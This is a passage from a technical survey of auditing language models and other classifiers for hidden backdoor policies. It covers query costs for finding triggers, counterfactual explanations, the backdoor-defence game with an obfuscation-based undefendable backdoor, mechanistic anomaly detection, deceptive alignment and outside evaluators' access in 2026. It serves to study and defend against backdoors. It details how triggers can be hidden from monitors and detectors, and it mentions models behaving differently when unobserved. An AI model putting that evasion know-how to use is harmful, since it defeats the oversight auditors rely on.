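A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, can compute a conjunction. It adds up the satisfied literals and subtracts k − 1. For the medical trigger, which requires a sedative, a nurse and no doctor, the sum is x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) − 2.

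| Literals met | Value before the threshold | Value after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each literal changes the value by one before the threshold is applied. After the threshold, an input that meets two literals gives the same value as one that meets none, so an auditor who can read only the thresholded value has to search through the patterns again.

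With 20 literals, the value before the threshold runs from −19 to 1. The auditor reads this value for any one input and for each of the 100 variants with one feature flipped. The rises and falls reveal the full rule, so the auditor doesn't need a triggering input. In principle, fewer than 101 readings could be enough, but the auditor needs at least 21, because each reading has 21 possible results and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁶ candidate triggers.

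In a real network, unrelated features would probably affect the value too. Suppose each satisfied literal raises it by 1 and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2. The auditor can take readings on random inputs and, for each feature, compare the average reading when the feature is present with the average when it is absent. About 2,200 readings are enough to classify all 100 features correctly with 99% probability.

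The auditor also has to find the right value among all the network's internal values. One run of the model produces every internal value, so the same 101 readings cover all of them. But if nothing identifies the trigger's value, the auditor has to work out which input each value indicates and submit it. With a million internal values, that takes up to a million queries, which is modestly fewer than the 4.8 million that random search takes for 20 literals and far fewer than the roughly 5 trillion it takes for 40.

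A network might not count all the literals in a single value. It could instead use ten units that each test two literals, and a later unit that combines the results. An auditor can easily find the literals in this design too. Each of the ten units fires on a quarter of random inputs, so 25 inputs have about a 99% chance of activating every unit at least once. Halving then finds the two literals behind each unit in at most 14 more readings per unit, for a total of about 165. A signature check is different because its intermediate values don't help an auditor produce a valid signature.

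### How the form of the rule affects the cost of reading it

An auditor with the complete model needs at most one query, to confirm that an input triggers the hidden policy. The rest of the work is computation, and the amount required depends on how the model stores the policy.

If the model is a decision tree, the auditor follows each path from the top to find those that end at an unsafe leaf. Any such path that doesn't contradict itself gives the feature values of a triggering input. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. A full tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes, whereas an auditor without access to the internals needs about 4,700 random queries for a 99% chance of reaching a single unsafe leaf at that depth. The auditor can check a DNF, an "or" of conjunctions, just as easily. The first conjunction that doesn't require a feature to be both present and absent describes a triggering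 input.

Other forms can make the answer hard to find. Suppose the rule is an "and" of many short "or" conditions, such as "a nurse or a pharmacist" and "a sedative or not a child". Each condition is easy to meet, but meeting one can break another. Deciding whether all of them can hold together is SAT, the standard hard problem about logical formulas, so deciding whether a general circuit can ever give an unsafe answer is NP-complete. A proposed triggering input is quick to check by running the circuit once, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

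The same holds for ReLU networks, because a few units can imitate such a formula. If a, b and c are literals with the value 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them holds and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the results for all m conditions and subtracts m − 1, so its output is 1 only if every condition holds. Anyone can quickly turn a formula into a network of this kind. The network has a triggering input exactly when the formula can be true.

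Rewriting the rule in a readable form doesn't avoid the problem, because the new form can be enormous. A rule that requires at least one feature from each of 33 groups of three mentions only 99 features. Written as a DNF, it needs a separate conjunction for every way to pick one feature from each group, about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ in all. A rule that is long to write out may still be easy to trigger, as this one is, because an input with all 99 features satisfies it.

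NP-completeness is about the hardest networks someone could build, so it doesn't show that a trained network is hard to analyse. Anyone who holds the weights can easily find a trigger of 20 literals by brute force. The hard cases are networks in which very few of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs set off the trigger and the structure gives no clue to which ones.

### Explanations as a middle level of access

A developer who won't hand over the weights may agree to explain individual answers. One common type of explanation is a counterfactual, an input that resembles the original but gets a different answer. When the features are yes-or-no, the nearest counterfactual changes the fewest of them.

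If the trigger is a conjunction, two nearest counterfactuals reveal all of it. The auditor asks for one for any input, and then for one for the opposite input, in which every feature has the other value. Here is the method on the medical trigger, with a fourth feature for whether it is Monday:

| Input | Nearest counterfactual | What the change reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1100 | a sedative and a nurse must be present |
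| 1111 | 1101 | a doctor must be absent |

To turn a safe input into a triggering one, the counterfactual has to satisfy every literal that the input fails, and it needs no other changes. Each literal fails on exactly one of two opposite inputs, so the counterfactuals for both inputs together reveal every literal. If one of the inputs is already triggering, its counterfactual breaks only one literal, but the opposite input fails all k, so its counterfactual reveals them all.

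The method needs two explained answers to find a trigger of any length. Detecting whether a trigger exists can take only one, because if a safe input has no counterfactual, every input is safe. If there are several triggers, the explanation leads to the nearest one, and the method may miss others further away.

Whoever produces the explanation has to do the work instead of the auditor. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how hard that work is for someone who can only query the model. It considers monotone rules, in which adding a feature never stops the behaviour. Finding some input that triggers the behaviour is then easy, but finding the nearest one can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with its distance. Trying every change of up to five features out of 100 takes about 79 million queries.

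Blanc and colleagues' method explores a decision tree that represents the model, without building the whole tree. A counterfactual one change away must differ in a feature that the tree tests on the input's own path. If the path tests 20 of 100 features, there are 20 candidates instead of 100. At two changes, there are at most 400 instead of 4,950. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of changes, and Blanc and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this for every monotone rule.

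### Linear models, decision paths and anchors

In XAudit, Yadav and colleagues ask a narrower question: whether one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, ever affects the model's answer. The auditor submits inputs, and the company that holds the model returns an answer and an explanation of a kind they agreed on beforehand.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the chosen feature. This works for any model but may be very slow. If the feature belongs to a 20-literal trigger, a pair reveals its effect only when the other 19 literals hold, so the auditor needs about 2.4 million pairs for a 99% chance of detecting it.

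For linear classifiers, one query with a counterfactual always gives the correct verdict. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This result assumes that features can take any numerical value and that "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance. The shortest way across the boundary changes the features in proportion to their weights. If a loan model has weights of 3 for income, −4 for debts and 0 for postcode, the counterfactual might raise income by 0.3 and lower debts by 0.4, but it will not change the postcode. Learning such a classifier from answers alone takes a number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of features.

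A conjunction of k literals is a linear rule over yes-or-no features, because it holds when the number of satisfied literals reaches k. If the features could take intermediate values and the model applied the same sum to them, one counterfactual would show which features the conjunction uses and whether each must be present or absent.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path that the input follows. If the chosen feature appears on the path, the audit ends. Otherwise, the auditor changes a feature on the path to reach a different branch, and repeats this until the chosen feature appears or no paths remain. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes. A tree for a 20-literal conjunction is a single chain of tests, and each path shows the first literal that fails, so the auditor can correct one literal at a time and trigger the policy within 21 queries.

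Yadav and colleagues ran this method 1,000 times on trees that they had trained on standard data sets. These are the average numbers of queries for trees of depth 15:

| Data set | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

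Every tree in these experiments used the chosen feature, often in dozens of places, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a feature that is present. To conclude that a feature has no effect, the auditor has to see every path, which takes as many queries as the worst case. The feature was also not well hidden in any of the trees. Testing random pairs revealed it within about 900 queries on average, far sooner than the same method would reveal a feature in a 20-literal trigger.

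An anchor is a weaker kind of explanation that gives a region around the input in which at least a stated share of inputs get the same answer. In the medical example, "no sedative" is an anchor for a safe answer, and it correctly identifies one literal that the input fails.

In the worst case, a truthful anchor covers only points that give the auditor no more information than the input itself did, and a linear classifier then takes about as many queries to audit as it would without explanations. Typical anchors helped more in the experiments. On the income data, adding up to 30 points from each anchor let the auditor estimate the classifier more accurately with less than half as many queries.

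Anchors that allow exceptions are poorly suited to finding hidden policies. If the trigger has 20 literals, 99.9999% of uniformly random inputs are safe, so "every input is safe" is a valid anchor at a required precision of 99%, even though it misses the policy entirely.

### If the explanations are false

These results depend on the company truthfully reporting both answers and explanations. If it answers from a different model, the auditor cannot tell. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real model and answer the queries.

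A company might also give true answers with false explanations. The auditor can test an anchor by sampling from the inputs it covers, but this takes more queries than the anchor saves. Checking the stated precision to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples. If the chosen feature changes the answer in 1% of random pairs, the auditor can detect this with about 460 pairs and no explanations.

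An auditor can check part of a counterfactual explanation with one query, which shows whether the suggested input gets a different answer. Verifying that it is the nearest such input can be computationally hard, but this hardly matters when the hidden rule is a conjunction, because the auditor can recover the rule from any triggering input by flipping features. A false claim that no counterfactual exists is more damaging. The auditor can refute it only by finding a triggering input unaided, so the explanation saves no queries.

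Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached those answers, so a model's account of its own answer is not an explanation in this sense.

### A probe and the deployment data it needs

Srivastava offers a formula for the value of looking inside. A probe is a test that uses the model's internals to judge whether an input meets the trigger. It is right about triggering inputs with probability α₁ and about other inputs with probability α₀. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. The theorem states that

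(18 / (γ² × error²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many from the test distribution, are enough to estimate the model's average loss in deployment to within the chosen error, with probability at least 1 − η. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of five percentage points with η = 5% takes about 61,700 samples of each. The trigger density in testing doesn't appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that probing bypasses the limits on black-box auditors.

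But the two auditors don't start with the same data. Srivastava's definitions let the white-box auditor sample inputs from deployment and deny this to the black-box auditor. With the same samples, a black-box auditor could submit them, score the answers and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, this takes

ln(2/η) / (2 × error²)

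samples. In the same example that is 738, with no probe at all. The deployment data remove the obstacle, and the comparison credits the internals with the result.

The proof also fails to account for how many inputs are flagged and unflagged when it corrects each group's average loss for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of deployment inputs are triggering, with a loss of 1, and all others have a loss of 0. The true average loss is 10%, but with the 90% probe, the formulas give 1.2%, no matter how many samples the auditor collects. Weighting each group by its size makes the terms that involve the probe cancel, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the losses.

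The auditor also cannot get the losses by sampling from the test distribution if triggers are rare there. If one test input in a million is a trigger, 61,700 samples have about a 94% chance of containing none, in which case they give no information about the loss on triggering inputs. A probe adds nothing to an estimate of average loss when the auditor can already score the inputs and answers. It may still be useful when nobody can tell a safe answer from an unsafe one, or when someone needs a warning before the model acts.

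### The argument over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box access and information about how the developer built the model. One reason they give is that testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions, whereas understanding the model's computation can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations. Likewise, if the internal values carry no information about whether the user is a nurse, a trigger cannot depend on the user being a nurse. One classifier's failure to find that information is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might find it.

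They also recommend attacks that alter a model's internal values directly instead of searching for an input. Such an attack could push a unit past its threshold and expose a hidden policy's unsafe behaviour before anyone knows the trigger. The auditor would still have to show that a real input can produce the same internal state.

Cen and Alur point out that much inside information doesn't settle how the finished model behaves, because the same training data or procedure can produce many different models. Only access to the trained model gives evidence about the one people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. An auditor with access to the model can also test situations that haven't yet occurred.

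Their further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice is true only of the inputs the auditor tries. A model with a 20-literal trigger has about a 91% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 100,000 random queries.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test to decide how much access an auditor needs beyond black-box queries. The auditor decides what to presume about the model and how often the test may be wrong, then works out what evidence would be enough. For hidden policies, this means that queries alone are practical if the auditor has to exclude ten-literal triggers under uniform inputs, but excluding 40-literal triggers would take too many, so the developer has to provide something else. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what developers should provide by default, since Cen and Alur think full access to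 the training pipeline is often unnecessary.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit the risk that giving auditors more access will lead to leaks. An auditor could run any analysis on the model through an interface that never releases the weights. The interface would need careful design, because some combinations of weights and internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the model. An auditor could also develop the analysis on a mock model and send it to the developer to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.

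### The terms for outside evaluators in 2026

Developers began to try the on-site option in 2026. Earlier that year, outside evaluators had less access. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, accessed the model through a programming interface that also showed its raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This is a form of grey-box access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account of the evaluation.

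In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them. This could help an auditor find a hidden policy as much as access to the weights, because an employee who knows what a data set was meant to teach can supply several literals in one conversation.

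Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the first weeks of this arrangement, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could check only part of the reasoning.

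OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking for models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's principles for assessors, reported in September by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, include time for the company to fix problems before publication.

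NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the terms don't meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to set up the programme voluntarily.

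Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Casper and colleagues had argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. The query counts support their argument. A finding of "no hidden policy" is strong evidence against a 20-literal trigger if the auditors ran 10 million well-chosen queries or read the rule from the weights, but it is almost no evidence if they ran 10,000 queries.

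## Judging a single input while the model is in use

A company that runs a model can also check each input as it arrives and withhold the answer if the input seems to trigger a hidden policy. This can work even when nobody can tell whether the model as a whole contains a backdoor, and the company doesn't have to find a triggering input first.

Suppose a model outputs "yes" or "no" for whether two medicines are dangerous together, and a hidden policy reverses the output for a few patients. A false "no" looks the same as a true one, so to judge an input, the company has to work out what the output would have been without the policy.

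### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues define this task as a game. Both sides know a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects an input x*.
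3. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. If the attacker cannot find an f* that meets the conditions in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin toss selects f*.

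### Why the triggering input must be random

If the attacker could choose the input x*, the defender would generally have no chance. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker could take two functions that agree on almost every input and choose as x* an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

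A random x* is still not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with uniformly distributed inputs and a class in which each function outputs yes on exactly one input. After seeing x*, the attacker sets f to the function that outputs yes on x*, and f* to the function that outputs yes on some other random input. Changing f to f* then removes an existing backdoor instead of adding one.

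Whichever way the coin lands, the defender now receives a function that returns yes on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. So no method lets the defender win more than about half the time, even though f and f* differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs.

The trick fails when the attacker has to choose f before x* is drawn. A random x* is almost never the one input on which f returns yes, so f almost always returns no on x*, and f* has to return yes there. The defender almost always wins by rejecting whenever the function returns yes on the given input.

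### Predicting the original answer by vote

The performance of a defender with unlimited computing time depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, conjunctions over 100 features have VC dimension 100. They can label the 100 inputs that each lack exactly one feature in every possible way, because a conjunction that requires exactly the features missing from a chosen group of these inputs is false on that group and true on the rest. Conjunctions cannot do this for any set of 101 inputs.

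Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's confidence can tend to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/(VC dimension). Their method adapts earlier work on poisoned training data:

1. Draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the given function's answers.
2. Use only this batch to predict the answer on the given input.
3. Repeat with many new batches.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

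The predictions estimate f's output, even if the defender holds f*, because f* agrees with f on nearly every input in the batches.

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, roughly the density of a 20-literal trigger under uniform inputs. Each batch then has 200,000 inputs. The proof uses a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth to make the predictions. With a VC dimension of d and m − 1 labelled inputs, the method errs on a new random input with probability at most d/m, which here is 100/200,000, or 0.05%.

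If the defender holds f, the vote fails only when more than half of the predictions are wrong. On average, at most 0.05% of them are wrong, so the vote fails at most 0.1% of the time.

If the defender holds f*, a batch may also contain an input on which f* differs from f. The chance of this is at most 200,000 × one in a million, or 20%. The vote fails only if at least a quarter of the batches contain such an input or at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong for other reasons. Because the 2,000 batches are independent, the chance of the first is below 0.005%. The chance of the second is at most 0.2%. Averaged over the coin toss, the method fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

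Voting removes only the errors that vary from batch to batch. Some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch, and voting doesn't help when most of the predictions are wrong. The random draw of x* also matters here because the 0.05% is an average over inputs. An attacker who could choose x* would pick a hard one. Larger batches would make the predictions more accurate, but more of the batches would then contain altered answers.

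The table gives the bounds for a class with VC dimension 100.

| Altered share (ε) | Inputs per batch | Voting fails at most | Failure that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | no useful bound | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1 million | 200,000 | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 million | 0.015% | 0.0005% |

The last column comes from an attack that works against any defender. The attacker takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives 99 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker labels the 99 at random to get f, then reverses only the label of x* to get f*. A random labelling with one label reversed is still a random labelling, so the defender can only guess on those 99 inputs. One of them comes up with probability 99ε, and the defender's guess is then wrong half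 the time.

Although a rare trigger is hard to find, this game gets easier for the defender as the trigger gets rarer, because fewer batches contain altered answers. The defender still needs a lot of computation. In the example where ε is one in a million, 2,000 batches require 400 million runs of the model.

Triggering inputs are also far more common in the game than they usually are in practice. If the model is altered and one input in a million triggers the policy, the bounds allow up to about 2,000 false alarms for each triggering input. A company could use such a method to send suspicious inputs to a slower check, but it couldn't treat every alarm as an attack.

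ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the proof guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if ε is below about 1 in 1.5 trillion, so under uniform inputs the trigger must have at least 41 literals. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC bounds suggest, and ARC points out that the defence would benefit from this too.

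### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if the defender can win in time polynomial in n and 1/δ whenever ε is below some threshold that is only polynomially small.

Every class that an efficient algorithm can PAC learn is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same voting method but makes each prediction with the PAC learner. The proof sets the learner's error and its chance of failure to δ/12 each, and slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes are then enough. For conjunctions over 100 features and δ = 1%, the defender needs 922 votes, each of which takes about 140,000 samples by the earlier formula for PAC learning. The method then works if ε is below about 1 in 700,000. A trigger needs at least 20 literals to be that rare.

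The defender also has the function and can run it on any input, so an efficient learner that needs membership queries is enough. Decision trees of polynomial size are therefore efficiently defendable under uniform inputs.

A class of functions can be easy to defend but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct an example from 2ⁿ functions with random answers. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. But nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because knowing its answers on some inputs does not help predict its answers on others.

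That defence works only because the attacker has no valid move. In a second version, each function's description lists the answer for one input separately, as an exception. The attacker can use this exception to change the answer on x*, but the defender can read the description and check whether the given input is the exception.

Both constructions assume that every program can consult the same enormous table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, could replace the table.

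### Circuits that cannot be defended efficiently

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, when two circuits give the same answers, no efficient observer can tell which one was rewritten. Cryptographers have constructed an obfuscator that is secure under well-studied assumptions, but it is far from practical.

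The attacker uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key gives the right answer at every other input, but at that input the right answer looks like a random bit to anyone who holds only the punctured key. The original function f is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. After seeing x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, adds the wrong answer for x* as an exception, and obfuscates the result to get f*.

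The proof connects the defender's two possible situations through a chain of four cases:

| Case | What the obfuscated circuit contains | Input | Why it looks the same as the case before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the full key | a new random input | |
| 2 | the full key | x* | x* is also a random input, independent of f |
| 3 | the punctured key and the right answer for x* | x* | the circuit gives the same answers everywhere, and obfuscation hides the change |
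| 4 | the punctured key and the wrong answer for x* | x* | the punctured key reveals nothing about which answer is right |

The defender receives case 1 when the function is f and case 4 when it is f*. If an efficient defender won 51% of the time, its chance of accepting would differ by two percentage points between cases 1 and 4. Cases 1 and 2 are identical, so the chance would have to change by at least one point between cases 2 and 3 or between cases 3 and 4. The first change would break the obfuscator, and the second would break the pseudorandom function. If both are secure, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

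This defence fails only because computing time is limited. With 100 features, f and f* differ on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. If each circuit can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, and the voting method would fail with probability at most about 10⁻²³. A defender who had the attacker's full key could also win easily by comparing the circuit's answer on the given input with the right one.

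Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender can protect shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, and nobody appears to have published an answer. No efficient algorithm can PAC learn these circuits if computing certain cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) strengthens the evidence that they are hard to learn by constructing pseudorandom functions in shallow circuits from more standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of solving linear equations with random errors. But a class that is hard to learn can still be easy to defend. Extending the proof for general circuits to shallow ones would also require the attacker's obfuscated circuits to be shallow.

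### How deep an input goes in a decision tree

For decision trees under uniform inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that runs the tree only once. The defender follows the given input to its leaf, counts the different features tested on the way, and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A uniformly random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and any deeper leaf with lower probability. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, a defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 20 or more raises a false alarm on less than 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

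A triggering input tends to reach a deep leaf because the altered tree has to separate it from nearly all other inputs. Suppose the original tree has 900 leaves, and x* reaches one at depth 10. The attacker can add ten more tests below that leaf, each checking that a new feature has the same value as in x*, and put the wrong answer at the end. The trigger is then a conjunction of 20 literals. The tree gains only ten leaves, but x* now reaches depth 20, so the defender rejects it. The defender's test doesn't use the tree's answer, so it works even if nobody can recognise a wrong one.

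If the attacker adds only five tests, x* reaches depth 15 and the defender accepts it, but the altered answer then applies to 1 in 32,768 inputs. A uniformly random input reaches any given leaf at depth 19 or less with probability at least 1 in 524,288. An auditor who can recognise the wrong answer therefore has a 99% chance of finding it with about 2.4 million random queries. In such a tree, the attacker has to choose between a trigger that random testing can find and one that the depth test can flag.

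The proven guarantee requires a much rarer trigger than this example does. An attacker may rebuild the whole tree, so that f and f* test different features on x*. f and f* then give different answers on every input that matches x* on all the features in both paths. If the paths have depths a and b, these inputs make up at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so ε must be at least that large. In principle, a trigger of up to 38 literals could escape the test if both paths have depth 19. The defender is guaranteed 99.9% confidence only if ε is below one in a trillion, which requires a trigger of at least 40 literals.

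The test also assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. If a path requires 20 features to be present and each appears independently in 90% of inputs, about 12% of inputs follow the whole path, so reaching its leaf is not suspicious. The defender could use the probability of reaching the leaf instead of the leaf's depth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests exist for other rules that divide the inputs into regions with one answer each, perhaps even when inputs are not uniform.

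They call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way the function computes its answer, as the depth test does. For logical formulas, one might try to flag inputs that produce a rare combination of values at some gate. An example by Thomas Read shows how a conjunctive trigger can avoid this. With four features, the original formula is "x₄ and x₃", and the altered one is

((x₁ or x₄x₂) x₂ or x₄x₃) x₃,

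where two features written together mean that both must be present. The altered formula gives a different answer only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are present and x₄ is absent.

The same pattern extends to 100 features, where the trigger is a conjunction of 100 literals and fires on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰. Even then, every gate receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of uniformly random inputs. The formula builds up the trigger one literal at a time, but each intermediate result is also true whenever x₁₀₀ and one other feature are present, which happens on a quarter of inputs. A defender could expose the trigger by first rewriting the formula as "x₁ to x₉₉ are all present, or x₁₀₀ and x₉₉ are present", but finding a good rewriting for an arbitrary formula is an unsolved problem.

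### What the guarantees assume

The game gives the defender white-box access. The depth test needs this access to see the path an input takes through the tree, but the proof for obfuscated circuits shows that even full access can be useless. The voting method uses only the function's outputs on random inputs and on the given input, so a defender with black-box access could run it. But the defender must know a class that contains both f and f*, and must be able to draw inputs from the distribution that produces x*. The guarantee does not cover a trigger that appears only in some other kind of input.

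The random trigger is the hardest assumption to justify, because an attacker who wants a policy to fire for nurses asking about sedatives has chosen the trigger deliberately. In their work on cleaning a model's answers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, but not the distribution or the correct answers. They can do this because they assume the correct answers follow a known pattern. Unlike the defender in the game, they also don't need to work out exactly what f would have said.

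Christiano and colleagues are interested in the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when it sees signs of training and uncooperatively when it doesn't. Such a trigger would come from the model's own reasoning, not from a random draw. ARC doubts that voting would work in this case, because new models trained on the suspect model's answers could develop the same problem. It is more hopeful about using information about how the model was trained, which could help in the same way that the attacker's key would expose the obfuscated backdoor. A later ARC post, which gives one researcher's view, describes this approach as central to ARC's plans. ARC would monitor training for structure as it forms, then use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

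The obfuscation result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only label poisoned training data. Kaneko proved that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn any rule such an attacker installs and then use it to judge new inputs.

Kaneko measured how many examples this takes when the trigger requires one to ten fixed strings to appear in a prompt. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then had the defender find likely triggers with Piccolo, which searches for them using the model's internals, and label inputs by the model's behaviour. The defender then needed no more examples than before for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The increase came from having to obtain good examples of the trigger, which the voting method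 doesn't need.

### Run-time checks on real models

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that draws one random function close to the given one and compares the two functions' answers on the input. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which it differs from the given one. Because f and f* are similar, the defender draws from nearly the same range of functions whether it is given f or f*. The bound on failure is a logarithmic factor worse than the bound for voting, but the defender needs one draw instead of many predictions. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the draw by making small random changes to the weights.

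Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a similar kind of sampling on trained networks. They make many slightly changed copies of a model and measure how well each copy still predicts the original model's answer to the new input. They also measure how well each copy predicts the known correct answers to a small set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input in the usual way, changes that help or harm its answers to the trusted inputs should have the same effect on its answer to the new one. A backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect those answers.

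In language models, this method ranked triggering inputs as more suspicious than normal ones at least 98% of the time across several types of backdoor. It also worked on models trained to disguise their internal activations. It doesn't assume a random trigger or a known class of functions, but its error rate has no proven limit. Even a method that ranks inputs well can produce many false alarms when triggering inputs are rare. If a detector flags 1% of normal inputs and one input in a million is triggering, there are about 10,000 false alarms for each triggering input.

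Results also vary between models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors that look for unusual internal activity. Some separated normal and anomalous inputs well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways of testing them.

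There is some theoretical support for spending more computation after an input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, 2025) study inputs designed to fool a model that has no backdoor. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task with many valid answers for each input. A defender who trains on about K examples and uses about √K more after seeing the attacker's inputs can withstand attackers who use about K examples. If the defender instead has to publish a fixed model trained on about K examples, attackers with little more than √K can defeat it. For K = 1 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, attackers need about 1,000 examples to defeat the fixed model, but a defender who uses about 1,000 extra examples after seeing the inputs can withstand attackers who use about 1 million.

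## Experiments with planted flaws and hidden behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. The theory predicts that success depends mostly on how often the flaw shows up, how much each answer reveals and what the auditor knows at the start. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly fit that prediction.

### Clinical models with planted flaws

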